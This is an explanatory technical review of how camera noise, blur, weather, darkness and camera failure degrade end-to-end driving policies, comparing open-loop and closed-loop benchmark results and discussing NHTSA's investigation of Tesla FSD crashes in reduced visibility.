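# Robustness of end-to-end driving policies to camera perturbations, and the evidence on learned latent filters

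## What is an end-to-end driving policy, and what counts as a perturbation?

An end-to-end driving policy is a neural network, trained as a whole, that turns sensor input, chiefly camera images, into steering and speed commands or a planned path. The older, modular design divides this work among separate programs: one finds lanes and vehicles, another predicts where the vehicles will go, a planner chooses a path, and a controller turns the wheel. Engineers can inspect each of those programs on its own. They largely lose that ability with an end-to-end policy, but the network can use anything in the image that helps it drive. This also means that a smear on the lens or a billboard beside the road can affect its steering.

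A perturbation is a change to the camera input that leaves the correct driving action the same or nearly so. Researchers have measured how driving worsens under many such changes and proposed several remedies. One is the latent filter, a learned component that passes only driving-relevant features from the network's internal summary of the scene to the part that chooses the action.

### From camera images to a planned path

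End-to-end driving policies predate modern deep learning. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) described a network with a single hidden layer of 29 units that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The network took in a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and a coarser image from a laser range finder. Each of its 45 output units represented a curvature, from sharp left to sharp right, and the van followed the curvature of the most active unit. After training on 1,200 computer-generated road images, the network drove the van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second, in sunny autumn weather. Pomerleau listed tests in other weather and lighting as future work.

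NVIDIA's DAVE-2 applied the same scheme to public roads with far more data. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) recorded about 72 hours of human driving with three cameras behind the windscreen, along with the driver's steering. They stored the steering as 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres, because r is infinite on a straight road. The network has nine layers and about 250,000 parameters. The first layer normalises the image, five convolutional layers detect visual patterns, and three fully connected layers compute 1/r from those patterns. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the mean squared difference between the network's 1/r and the driver's.

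A network trained only on images from the middle of the lane has no examples of how to get back there. Bojarski and colleagues therefore added images from side cameras, as well as artificially shifted and rotated images, and paired each with the steering that would return the car to its proper position within two seconds. On the road, the trained network used only the centre camera. It steered for about 98% of a typical drive in New Jersey, excluding lane changes and turns onto other roads. The engineers later called the system PilotNet, and *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) lists ALVINN among the system's sources.

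DAVE-2 controlled only steering. Later policies often control speed too. For example, *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026) defines the policy as a function π from the latest camera frame, or a short run of frames, to a steering angle and a throttle value. Many policies also receive a navigation command such as "turn left at the next intersection", because the correct steering for the same image of a junction depends on the destination.

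Many current policies output waypoints or trajectories instead of wheel and pedal commands, a shift that Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. These are series of positions that the car should reach over the next few seconds, and a separate controller follows them. A path is easier to check than a steering angle because software can test whether it leaves the road or hits another vehicle before the car moves. Some of these planners, such as UniAD (2023), also detect objects and predict traffic as intermediate steps. Guan and colleagues still count them as end-to-end because their designers organised these steps around the final plan.

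The newest planners add language. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super, a 34-billion-parameter model announced in August 2026, produces a trajectory and can explain its driving decisions in words. NVIDIA compresses it to about 2 billion parameters for use in cars, according to a Japanese conference report, 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026).

### Training, latent states and world models

DAVE-2 uses imitation learning, which trains the network to match what an expert did in the same situation. A known weakness of this method is that errors compound. Experts rarely drive badly, so once the policy drifts off the expert's line, it receives images unlike those in its training data, makes a larger error and drifts further.

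Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The policy acts, usually in a simulator, a formula assigns a reward to every step, and training increases the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode. In *CARLA*, Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) trained one policy by imitation and another by reinforcement learning in the open-source simulator that the paper introduced. The imitation policy learned from about 14 hours of human driving. The reinforcement-learning policy practised for 10 million steps, roughly 12 days of continuous driving. Its five-term reward increased with speed and progress towards the goal, and decreased with collision damage, overlap with the sidewalk and overlap with the opposite lane. Neither objective penalises a policy for responding to irrelevant parts of the image, as long as the response does no harm on the training roads.

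The network summarises what the camera has recorded in a vector of numbers called the latent state, from which it computes the driving command. ALVINN's 29 hidden units are a very small example. A world model is a network that takes a latent state and a possible action and predicts the next latent state and the reward. Repeating the prediction gives an imagined drive, which takes much less computation than a simulated one with rendered images. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) describes systems that train a policy largely on such imagined drives, and notes that small prediction errors accumulate as the drive gets longer. If the camera image is perturbed, the imagined drive may also start from a wrong latent state.

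### What counts as a perturbation

It helps to sort perturbations by what they change.

A corruption is a perturbation that degrades the camera image without changing the layout of the road. Some corruptions affect only the sensor signal, such as electronic noise, blur, compression artefacts and dropped frames. Others affect the camera's view of the road, such as rain, fog, glare, darkness and dirt on the lens.

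A perturbation can also come from the scene itself, even when the image is sharp. A distractor is an object or pattern that should not affect the driving decision, such as an advertisement or an odd building. Unfamiliar scenery as a whole can act as a distractor. An attacker may put a pattern on a sign, on the road surface or into the digital image. Attacks differ from random noise, which disturbs a network only by chance, because the attacker searches for the pattern that disturbs it most.

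Published studies classify perturbations in other ways. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, sort some forty synthetic camera perturbations into noise, blur, weather and light, distortion, graphic patterns and colour, and apply each at five severity levels. Mallak and Maalouf instead describe a driving environment by five factors (scene, season, weather, time of day and the other road users present) and count how many differ from the training conditions. Their conditions are out-of-distribution (unlike the training data) but have no common scale of strength, so night, for example, has no severity level.

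Some changes to the camera image should change how a policy drives. Rain changes the road's appearance and also reduces its grip, which lengthens braking distance, so a policy is right to brake earlier. Dense fog shortens the distance at which an obstacle becomes visible, so a careful driver slows down. Driving more slowly in such conditions is therefore not necessarily worse. Adding rain or fog to the image with software doesn't change the tyres' grip, which makes it easier to isolate the image's effect but tests bad weather less completely. When Lambertenghi and colleagues fed altered images to a Volkswagen Passat as it drove down a real street, they held its speed at 20 km/h, so it could not respond by slowing down.

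Bojarski and colleagues also call the shifts and rotations of their training images "perturbations", but a picture taken half a metre to the left requires different steering, so under the definition above it is a new driving situation, not a perturbation. Mallak and Maalouf's fifth factor is a borderline case because an animal in the road may require a different response from a car.

### Sensitivity and robustness

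Let x be a clean image and x′ the perturbed version, z(x) the latent state that the network computes from x, and π(x) its command. Sensitivity is the change in the latent state or the command for a given change in the input:

latent sensitivity = ‖z(x′) − z(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖

command sensitivity = ‖π(x′) − π(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖

The double bars stand for the size of a difference. Experimenters often leave out the denominator and report the change at a stated severity level. Comparing latent sensitivity between two networks requires care because the scale of a latent state is arbitrary. Halving every number in the latent state and doubling the next layer's weights on those numbers halves the measured latent sensitivity without changing the commands.

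Robustness concerns how well the car drives. If P is any performance measure on which higher is better, then

relative drop = (P_clean − P_perturbed) / P_clean

Absolute completion rates belong beside the relative drop, because a policy with a smaller drop can still perform worse. A policy that completes 90% of its drives on clean images and 72% on perturbed ones has a relative drop of 20%. A policy that goes from 40% to 38% has a relative drop of only 5%, but it completes fewer drives under both conditions.

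Low sensitivity doesn't guarantee good driving either. A policy that held the wheel straight whatever the camera recorded would have zero sensitivity to every perturbation, but it would leave the road at the first bend. Lambertenghi and colleagues found a milder case when they tested a network modelled on DAVE-2. They applied high-pass filtering, which keeps edges and removes smooth areas of an image. On recorded images, the mean squared change in steering output was only 0.10, against 2.66 for synthetic snowflakes, the most disruptive perturbation. In the moving car, high-pass filtering at the highest severity level still led to a collision after 96% of the route.

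### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

In open-loop evaluation, researchers run the policy on recorded data and compare its outputs with a reference. The policy's commands do not move the car, so they do not affect later images. In closed-loop evaluation, the policy drives the car, in simulation or on a road, and each command changes the next image. The two methods can rank the same policies differently.

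CARLA is the standard simulator for closed-loop work. It renders artificial towns with traffic and pedestrians, and its first version offered 18 combinations of weather and light. It also supplies exact depth, a label for every pixel and the position of every moving object. These data are called privileged information because a simulator can provide them, for instance as a training aid, but a real car's sensors cannot. CARLA's images look artificial, and VISTA avoids this by starting from recordings of real drives. It computes where the policy's command has moved the virtual car, finds the recorded frame taken nearest to that position, projects the frame into three dimensions and renders it from the car's new viewpoint (Amini, Wang and colleagues, 2021, *VISTA 2.0*). The result looks like a real road, but only close to the path that the recording car took.

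The measures that recur in the literature are these:

| Measure | What it records | Usual setting |
|---|---|---|
| Steering error | Mean squared difference between the policy's steering and a reference | Open loop |
| Path error | Distance in metres between planned and recorded positions, averaged over the path or taken at its end | Open loop |
| Collision rate | How often a planned path or an actual drive hits something | Both |
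| Cross-track error | Sideways distance in metres from a reference path | Closed loop |
| Success rate | Share of drives that meet the test's goal, such as arriving within a time limit | Closed loop |
| Driving score | Share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for infractions | Closed loop |
| Return | Sum of rewards in an episode | Closed loop |

Steering error depends heavily on what the network's steering is compared with. Bojarski and colleagues compared it with a human driver's, while Lambertenghi and colleagues compared it with the same network's output on the clean image, so their figure measures sensitivity to the perturbation. Return depends heavily on the reward formula, so returns from studies with different rewards are not comparable.

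Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the rules of the simulator's public competition, the driving score for a route is the percentage completed multiplied by a penalty factor of 1 / (1 + the sum of the infraction coefficients). The coefficient is 0.70 for a collision with a vehicle and 0.40 for running a red light. If a policy completes 80% of a route, hits one car and runs one red light, the penalty factor is 1 / (1 + 0.70 + 0.40), or 0.476, and the driving score is 80 × 0.476 = 38.1 out of 100.

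Until March 2025 the competition multiplied penalties together. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each collision with a vehicle multiplied the score by 0.60 and each red light run multiplied it by 0.70, so the same drive would have scored 80 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 33.6. The organisers changed the rule because entrants had found that they could score higher by stopping early. For example, a policy that hits two cars in each half of a route would have scored 18.0 by stopping halfway but only 13.0 by finishing. The new rule gives it 20.8 for stopping halfway and 26.3 for finishing. CARLA advises against comparing results across the two versions, and the same caution applies to driving scores in research papers, which may follow either rule.

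## How much do noise, blur, weather and darkness degrade driving?

Noise, blur, weather and darkness can eliminate anywhere from almost none to most of a policy's successful drives. The loss depends on the perturbation, the policy's training data and the roads in the test. Mallak and Maalouf measured it in closed loop in the VISTA simulator. Other groups altered recorded images and measured how far the planned path strayed from the recorded one. The US regulator is investigating nine crashes of Tesla cars on public roads in glare, fog and dust.

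### Night, city streets and combined changes

Mallak and Maalouf trained their main policies on recordings from one environment: a rural road on a dry summer day, with cars as the only other traffic. They then changed one, two or three of their five factors and ran 100 test episodes in each new environment. Each episode lasted 200 steps at 30 frames per second, or just under seven seconds. The policy succeeded if it reached the end without an event such as a collision or a lane departure. Because the episodes are so short, a policy that succeeds in 90% of them would still fail about once every 67 seconds if its failures were independent.

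Moving from country roads to city streets reduced success by 31.2% on average, and moving from day to night reduced it by 31.0%. Replacing the cars with animals reduced it by 10.3%, and moderate rain reduced it by 6.9%. Moving from summer to autumn reduced success by 9.6% and from summer to spring by 15.2%, but for a policy trained in autumn, moving to spring reduced it by 84.6%. For a policy trained at night, moving to day reduced success by 67.4%, a larger drop than from day to night. The paper's autumn policy was trained on a single recorded drive, so a lack of data may explain part of its loss.

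The averages also hide large differences between networks. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes for four policies. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another. A recurrent network carries information from one frame to the next.

| Policy | No change | One change | Two changes | Three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, one frame | 100 | 40.9 | 40.7 | 39.2 |
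| Vision transformer, one frame | 100 | 63.3 | 56.3 | 49.4 |
| Vision transformer, 16 frames | 61.0 | 60.5 | 46.3 | 36.9 |
| Convolutional and recurrent network, 16 frames | 59.0 | 54.0 | 45.3 | 39.4 |

The first change caused most of the performance loss in the single-frame policies. Policies that used features from large pretrained image networks lost much less and stayed above 80% throughout.

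The transformer did worse in changed environments with a short video than with a single frame. Its mean success rate was 49.2% with 16 frames, which cover about one second, and 57.2% with one. The convolutional network improved from 40.4% to 47.0% when it had 16 frames and a recurrent part. The reason to expect video to help at night or in rain is that a lane marking that is invisible in one frame may show up in the next.

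Mallak and Maalouf describe the multi-frame policies as more resilient to a first change, and the multi-frame transformer's success rate fell by only half a percentage point, from 61.0%. However, the single-frame transformer still completed more episodes after one change. The multi-frame policies failed about four in ten episodes in the environment they were trained on, so their results may reflect a weak training set-up more than any general drawback of video.

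The effect of combined changes did not follow simply from the effect of each change alone. City streets alone reduced successes by 31.1% and night alone by 31.0%. If the two acted independently, together they would reduce successes by 52.5%, but the measured drop was 28.6%, smaller than for either change alone. The drop was much larger, 81.0%, when the change from day to night was combined with a change from spring to summer, and adding animals raised it only slightly, to 82.6%. Combining three changes without night (city streets, rain and animals) reduced successes by 22.3%.

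Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting makes edges visible again in a city at night. Some recordings may also have been harder to drive than others. VISTA builds its scenes from real drives, so a night test uses a different recording from a day test, and probably a different stretch of road. One of the policies with pretrained features succeeded in 60.6% of city episodes on a dry day, 80.7% in rain and 84.8% at night. Rain doesn't make a street easier to drive, so the dry daytime recordings were probably harder for some other reason, such as sharper bends. If so, part of the 31% loss in the city comes from the streets in those recordings.

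The training environment also affects the results. Mallak and Maalouf trained one transformer on five winter drives in snow and another on five dry summer drives. When one condition differed from training, the winter policy succeeded in 98.0% of episodes and the summer policy in 65.5%. When three conditions differed, the rates were much closer, at 40.5% and 36.3%. However, the one-change tests were not the same for both policies. Changing only the season for the winter policy would have required a snowy road in summer, so its one-change tests probably included few seasonal changes.

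### Altered images of recorded drives

When researchers add corruptions in software, they can run a planner on the same frame with and without them, so the road is the same in both tests.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *RobustE2E*, applied 17 corruptions at five severity levels to nuScenes, a dataset with about 15 hours of driving in Boston and Singapore. They grouped the corruptions into noise, blur, weather and digital distortions such as compression and altered contrast. They count four end-to-end systems but tested only two planners, UniAD and ST-P3, on the 17 corruptions. ST-P3 is a simpler camera-only planner with one stage each for perception, prediction and planning. Their closed-loop tests, in CARLA and with a small robot car, used only deliberate attacks on the image.

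UniAD's average path error was 1.08 metres on clean images and between 1.27 and 1.32 metres on corrupted ones, depending on the type of corruption. ST-P3's error rose from 1.58 metres on clean images to 2.26 metres in artificial weather, 2.50 under digital distortion, 3.28 under blur and 4.07 under noise. Its collision rate rose from 0.09% on clean images to 4.12% under noise.

Jiang and colleagues attribute UniAD's smaller losses to its larger number of intermediate tasks, which can compensate for one another's errors. Comparing two planners can't establish that, because they differ in many other ways. UniAD's planned path may also have depended very little on the vehicles it tracked, at least on these roads. Under blur, its score for tracking other road users fell from 0.576 to 0.093, but its path error rose by only 20%.

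Later tests used a wider range of planners and complicated these findings. *RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced RoboDriveBench, a benchmark for planners that use vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text, here the coordinates of the path. The benchmark applies six sensor corruptions to 5,689 nuScenes frames at three severity levels and averages the results over the levels. It also includes garbled and malicious text instructions, which are not camera perturbations.

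The table shows the camera-only planners. UniAD and VAD do not use language. Liao and colleagues rebuilt DriveVLM and OpenEMMA from their published descriptions, and RoboDriveVLM is their own model. Each cell gives the average path error in metres, then the collision rate in per cent.

| Planner | Clean | Dark | Bright | Snow | Fog | Rain | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.66 / 0.13 | 0.84 / 0.35 | 0.82 / 0.52 | 1.05 / 0.69 | 0.81 / 0.56 | 0.91 / 0.59 | 1.18 / 1.18 |
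| VAD | 0.72 / 0.22 | 0.77 / 0.45 | 0.74 / 0.32 | 1.11 / 0.89 | 0.75 / 0.30 | 0.81 / 0.53 | 0.96 / 0.62 |
| DriveVLM | 0.69 / 0.29 | 0.85 / 0.50 | 0.81 / 0.45 | 0.86 / 0.49 | 0.81 / 0.44 | 0.77 / 0.46 | 0.77 / 0.38 |
| OpenEMMA | 0.95 / 0.58 | 1.09 / 0.55 | 1.08 / 0.53 | 1.10 / 0.58 | 1.08 / 0.57 | 1.09 / 0.57 | 1.09 / 0.54 |
| RoboDriveVLM, camera only | 0.43 / 0.18 | 0.65 / 0.31 | 0.56 / 0.26 | 0.49 / 0.21 | 0.62 / 0.29 | 0.52 / 0.21 | 0.53 / 0.22 |

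UniAD, the more robust planner in 2024, had the largest path error under motion blur, and its collision rate was roughly double that of any other planner. The most damaging corruption varied by planner. Snow was the worst for VAD. Snow hardly affected the camera-only RoboDriveVLM, but darkness raised its error by about half.

Liao and colleagues conclude that language-based planners are more robust to sensor corruption. Their main evidence is the ratio of the corrupted collision rate to the clean one. Under motion blur, the ratio was 908% for UniAD and 93% for the language-based OpenEMMA. UniAD's clean rate of 0.13% corresponds to about seven of the 5,689 frames, so a modest number of extra collisions produces a large ratio. In darkness, the ratio was 269% for UniAD and 96% for OpenEMMA, whose ratio was low because its clean results were already poor. UniAD still had the lower collision rate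 in darkness, 0.35% against 0.55%.

Liao and colleagues also tested a version of RoboDriveVLM with radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Its path error was 0.39 metres on clean data and at most 0.42 metres under five of the six corruptions, even though the researchers corrupted the lidar data too. The error rose to 0.57 metres in darkness, the only condition in which they left the lidar data intact, because lidar doesn't need daylight. The planner evidently still relied on its cameras even when it had intact lidar data.

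### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

These figures can't be put in one list to find the most dangerous condition, as the results for UniAD show. Jiang and colleagues and Liao and colleagues both tested it on nuScenes, but the first group reports a clean path error of 1.08 metres and the second 0.66 metres. A likely reason is that nuScenes studies average the error along the path in different ways. Blur raised the error by 20% in the first study, across four types of blur at five severity levels, and by 79% in the second, which tested motion blur at three levels.

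A benchmark's designers choose its severity levels, so level 3 fog may not hide as much of the road as level 3 noise, and two programs may produce different fog at level 3. A ranking of corruptions therefore partly reflects how strong the designers made each one. It also doesn't account for how often drivers meet each condition.

Percentages of different measures are even harder to compare. Darkness raised UniAD's path error by 27% in the second study, and night cut the success of Mallak and Maalouf's policies by 31%. The first figure is an increase of 18 centimetres in distance from a recorded path, which could be harmless on a wide road but cause a collision next to a parked car. The second figure is based on how many episodes ended in failure, so it includes the effect of any errors that built up as the car drove. The policies, the roads and the source of the darkness also differed.

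Comparisons are safer within a single study, for the same planner on the same frames with the same measure.

### Does the model use the image at all?

OpenEMMA's path error was between 1.08 and 1.10 metres under all six corruptions. Fog, darkness and motion blur remove very different information from an image, so such uniform errors are suspicious. OpenEMMA receives one front-camera image and the car's speed and path curvature over the previous five seconds. On a straight road, a planner could extend that recent motion and stay close to the recorded path with little information from the camera.

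If a model scores almost as well with a black image as with the original, we learn little from its robustness to blur or fog. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 vision-language models. Its benchmark, DriveBench, contains questions about driving scenes, such as where a vehicle is heading or what the car should do next. The models answered the questions with clean images, with 15 kinds of corruption and with black images. Another language model, GPT-3.5, graded the answers and their explanations.

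OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 75.8 out of 100 on planning questions with clean images, 75.4 with corrupted images and 73.2 with black images. On questions about the car's own next movement, it scored higher with black images (50.0) than with clean ones (45.4). People's scores on the same kind of question fell from 69.5 with clean images to 54.1 with corrupted ones, so the corruptions had removed information that a human needs.

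The grader rewarded good explanations, so a fluent answer could score well even if it was wrong. Xie and colleagues also measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions about how other road users were moving, where guessing among the three options gives about 33%. GPT-4o answered 59.0% correctly with clean images and 59.5% with black ones. Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, went from 56.5% to 58.5%. But the largest version of Alibaba's Qwen2-VL fell from 60.0% to 23.5%, and Phi-3 fell from 54.5% to 17.5%. All four models scored within six points of one another on clean images, so those scores did not show which models needed the images to answer.

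A model can answer without a picture because the question contains clues, such as which camera recorded the object and where in the frame it appeared. A model may also have learned a default answer during its earlier training. "Going straight" was the correct answer to 78.6% of the questions about the car's own movement in the question set that Xie and colleagues started from, though they rebalanced the answers for DriveBench. LLaVA-1.5, an open model, answered "going ahead" under every corruption.

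The smaller version of LLaVA-1.5 correctly identified the type of weather corruption in 69.7% of cases when asked directly, but mentioning the corruption in a driving question barely changed its accuracy. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 13 points when the question mentioned darkness and by 8 points when it mentioned snow. Xie and colleagues found that models' answers were more hesitant after such a mention, and some were that the image was too poor to judge. Without the mention, the answers tended to be confident despite the corruption.

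These models date from 2023 and 2024, and they answered questions instead of driving, so their scores don't describe current planners. The black-image test would work just as well on a planner, with path error as the measure. Neither RobustE2E nor RoboDriveBench reports such a test, so UniAD's mild losses in RobustE2E and OpenEMMA's flat errors in RoboDriveBench could also mean that these planners rely little on the camera images.

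### Failed cameras

A broken camera is the closest real equivalent of a black image. In the University of Waterloo master's thesis *Safety Risk Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems Under Perception Degradation*, Delcore (2026) tested UniAD and ST-P3 under 24 conditions of weather, lighting, image distortion and sensor failure. When cameras failed, UniAD detected no objects, while ST-P3 produced noisy detections of objects that did not exist.

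UniAD's empty scene could keep a planner from braking when it should, whereas ST-P3's phantom obstacles could make a planner brake or swerve unnecessarily. A monitor that looks for erratic detections could catch ST-P3's failure but would miss UniAD's, because an empty list of objects is also the correct output on an empty road.

Delcore built a monitor of this general kind, a separate program that uses the planner's intermediate outputs to predict how far the risk has risen above its normal level. The risk measure combines the time and distance to a possible incident with the severity of the impact. The planner's early stages provided the most useful signals. Monitors trained on severe conditions also worked in milder ones, but those trained on mild conditions failed badly in severe ones. A developer who tests only in light fog could therefore overestimate how well a monitor will work in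 heavy fog.

### Tesla's crashes in reduced visibility

Tesla's cars have a monitor with a similar purpose, and the US road-safety regulator is investigating whether it works. The cars' Full Self-Driving software (FSD) drives from camera images while a human supervises. Its degradation detection system is supposed to notice when the cameras no longer provide a good view and warn the driver.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in reduced visibility on 17 October 2024. It upgraded this to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026 because of nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and is the stage that typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is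 one step away from having to recall FSD*. NHTSA was also examining six other crashes for a possible connection, FOX 29's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* reported.

NHTSA (2026) is assessing whether Tesla's FSD detects reduced visibility and alerts the driver in time to respond, which is a narrower question than how well it drives in fog. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert "until immediately before the crash occurred", according to the filing quoted in *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is on the cusp of a recall*. Tesla began work on an update in 2024, after a fatal crash in 2023. The update might have prevented only three of the nine crashes, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*.

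On 2 July 2026, NHTSA demanded more data from Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The letter contains 24 requests, due by 12 August, according to *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (快科技, 2026), an article from a Chinese technology news outlet. One request concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Tesla's cars once combined cameras with radar, which the company began to remove in 2021. Another request concerns a 2024 change that turned the visibility warning from red to yellow and removed its sound. The investigation still appeared to be open on 5 December 2026, when *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-generated news item, described it without mentioning a recall or a closure.

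Vehicle logs from such a case can show what the cameras recorded, whether a warning came and how many seconds before the impact. These records are valuable because they come from real glare and dust, which software corruptions only imitate.

The nine crashes are not enough to calculate how much poor visibility raises FSD's crash rate. That would also require the distance FSD drove in fog and glare and its crash rate in clear conditions. The agency selected these crashes because they happened in poor visibility, so the fact that all nine did is not evidence of an effect. Electrek also reports that Tesla may have under-reported related crashes, so the count of nine could be too low.

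It is also difficult to attribute a single crash to one cause, because the driving network may have missed the obstacle, the monitor may have failed to recognise the poor image, and the driver may have been too slow to take over. The software also changed over the period. Tesla only began giving customers an end-to-end version of FSD in early 2024, after the fatal crash, so that crash provides little evidence about end-to-end policies.

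Engineers could test whether glare contributed to a recorded crash by replaying it in simulation with the glare removed. If the car then stopped in time, the glare would be a likely cause of the driving error. To test whether radar would have prevented the crash, they would need a second replay with realistic radar data and driving software that can use it.

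## Do errors on recorded images predict failures in a moving car?

Large errors on recorded images predict failures in a moving car, but a policy can also fail on the road when those errors are small. Lambertenghi and colleagues ran the same network on recordings and in a real car. Of the perturbations they tried on the road, the six with the largest steering errors on the recordings all made the car fail. So did nine others with smaller errors, including a few that had barely changed the steering on the recordings.

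One likely reason is that a small error that is always in the same direction can push a moving car off its path, while a larger error that keeps changing direction may barely change its path.

### Three tests of the same perturbations

Lambertenghi and colleagues tested 41 camera perturbations on a steering-only network modelled on DAVE-2. They also tested 31 lidar perturbations on a modular system that detects obstacles and plans a path on a map. They did all the driving on a 450-metre public street with three curves and no lane markings. Parked cars take up part of the right-hand lane, so the correct path changes from day to day.

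The offline test used 128 seconds of driving recorded in cloudy weather. It measured changes in steering in radians at the steering wheel, so a mean squared error of 1 corresponds to a typical error of about a sixth of a turn.

They then replayed recordings on the car's own computers to time how long each perturbation took to compute. The camera delivers a frame every 33 milliseconds, so any perturbation that took longer would have delayed the steering. Five were too slow: rain, fog, zoom blur, Poisson noise and phase scrambling, which garbles the image's structure. The fog took 288 milliseconds per frame on average, and at 20 km/h the car travels 1.6 metres in that time. A road test with this fog would have measured the effects of both the delay and the fog. Leaving these perturbations out was reasonable, but it means the road tests included neither synthetic fog nor falling rain.

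The researchers tested the other 36 on the road. They began at severity level 5 and tried lower levels only if the car failed.

### How the car failed

The paper distinguishes five types of failure.

| Failure | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Erratic start | The steering swung too violently for the drive to begin | Snowflakes, levels 2 to 5 |
| Understeer | The car turned too little in a bend and drifted outward | Sun glare, levels 3 to 5 |
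| Oversteer | The car turned too sharply and left its path | JPEG compression, levels 3 to 5 |
| Road departure | The car left a straight section after sideways error had built up | One drive on a road that was really wet |
| Collision | The car hit a fixed obstacle, such as a parked car | False colours, levels 3 to 5 |

The same perturbation could cause different failures at different strengths. Cutout, which blanks out parts of the image, caused understeer at level 3 but an erratic start at levels 4 and 5. With false colours, the car completed between 13% and 57% of the route before it hit something.

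Perturbations with the same offline error could have different results on the road. Gaussian noise and pixelation both had a mean squared error of 0.10, averaged over the severity levels. The car completed the route with Gaussian noise at level 5, but with pixelation at level 5 it oversteered and failed after 72% of the route. JPEG compression had an error of 0.35 and caused failures from level 3 upwards. Synthetic raindrops had a higher error, 0.80, but the car completed the route at level 5. It also completed the route when the network received only the outlines of objects, which had an offline error of 0.65.

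The synthetic raindrop test clearly made the network look more robust than it was. When Lambertenghi and colleagues later drove the same network with real drops on the windscreen, it failed in all three attempts, after 35% to 61% of the route. They used a longer stretch of the street for these drives, so the comparison isn't exact.

Lambertenghi and colleagues also looked for poor driving in the runs that the car completed. With altered white balance, one of the mildest perturbations offline, the car's average cross-track error was 1.02 metres, which they treat as a noticeable deviation. But the same network averaged 1.18 metres on the longer route with no perturbation, so an error of about a metre may be normal for it. Steering jitter, the average change from one command to the next, is more informative. It was 13.13 with histogram equalisation, which redistributes the image's brightness,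 and 2.74 with a pattern of zigzag lines, although the car completed the route with both at level 5.

### How well offline error predicted failure

Lambertenghi and colleagues calculated rank correlations, which are 1 if the perturbations fall in the same order on both measures and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation between offline squared error and failure rate on the road was 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.64), and the correlation between offline error and steering jitter was 0.50. None of the five combinations of perturbation and severity with the largest offline error were among the five with the highest failure rate.

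The lack of overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because the top five by failure rate is largely arbitrary. The results give only one outcome for each severity level, so the failure rate of a combination appears to be either 0% or 100%. About three dozen combinations failed and would tie for first place, so a top five chosen from them could easily miss the five with the largest offline errors, even if all of those had failed too.

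In the same results, six of the 36 perturbations tested on the road had an average squared error above 1 offline, and all six caused a failure. Nine of the other 30 also caused a failure. A developer who rejected a network only when the error exceeded 1 would have had no false alarms but would have missed nine of the 15 harmful perturbations. Lowering the threshold enough to catch pixelation would also have flagged many perturbations that the car handled at full strength.

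For the lidar system, offline results predicted failures less well, with a correlation of 0.40 between lost detections and failure rate. Under one kind of impulse noise, the system still found 96% of the obstacles it had found on clean data, yet it failed at all three severity levels. It completed the route under one method of thinning out the lidar points, even though it kept only 74% of its detections. Lambertenghi and colleagues noticed that the system sometimes lost a vehicle for a few frames. Such a gap barely changes an average over the whole recording, but a planner may steer towards a parked car during it.

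These correlations come from one car, one street and a small network with a 2016 design, which was trained on the same street in a different season. The network completed one of three drives on a wet road, so the result of a single drive could have been misleading. Newer planners that output a path may behave differently, because the controller that follows the path can smooth out some of the jitter.

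### Why a small steady error matters more than jitter

Suppose that a perturbation makes the front wheels point 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees, too far to the left. The car is on a straight road, and nothing corrects the error. For small angles, the car's heading changes at a rate of vδ/L, where v is its speed, δ the steering error and L the wheelbase, the distance between the front and rear axles. The heading error therefore grows in proportion to time, and the sideways offset y grows with the square of time:

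y ≈ v²δt² / (2L)

At 20 km/h, v is 5.56 metres per second. With a wheelbase of 2.8 metres, about that of the Passat,

y ≈ (5.56² × 0.01 / 5.6) t² ≈ 0.055 t² metres

The car is 5.5 centimetres off its path after one second, 22 centimetres after two, and a metre after about 4.3 seconds, when it has travelled 24 metres. At 40 km/h, it would be a metre off after the same distance, but in half the time.

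Now suppose that the error has the same typical size, 0.01 radians, but takes a new random value in every frame and averages zero. Most of the errors cancel. The typical offset after t seconds is

σ_y ≈ (v²σ / L) √(Δt · t³ / 3)

where σ is the typical steering error and Δt the time between frames. At 30 frames per second, the typical offset after 4.3 seconds is about 10 centimetres, a tenth of the offset from the steady error. A real car would probably stray less still, because its steering can't fully follow a command that changes 30 times a second.

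Both errors have the same mean squared error because squaring removes the sign. In most cars the steering wheel turns about 15 times as far as the front wheels, so an error of 0.01 radians at the front wheels is 0.15 at the steering wheel, and its square is 0.0225. Only four of the 41 camera perturbations had a mean squared error that small. The car completed the route at level 5 with all four, so their errors probably changed direction often, or the network corrected them.

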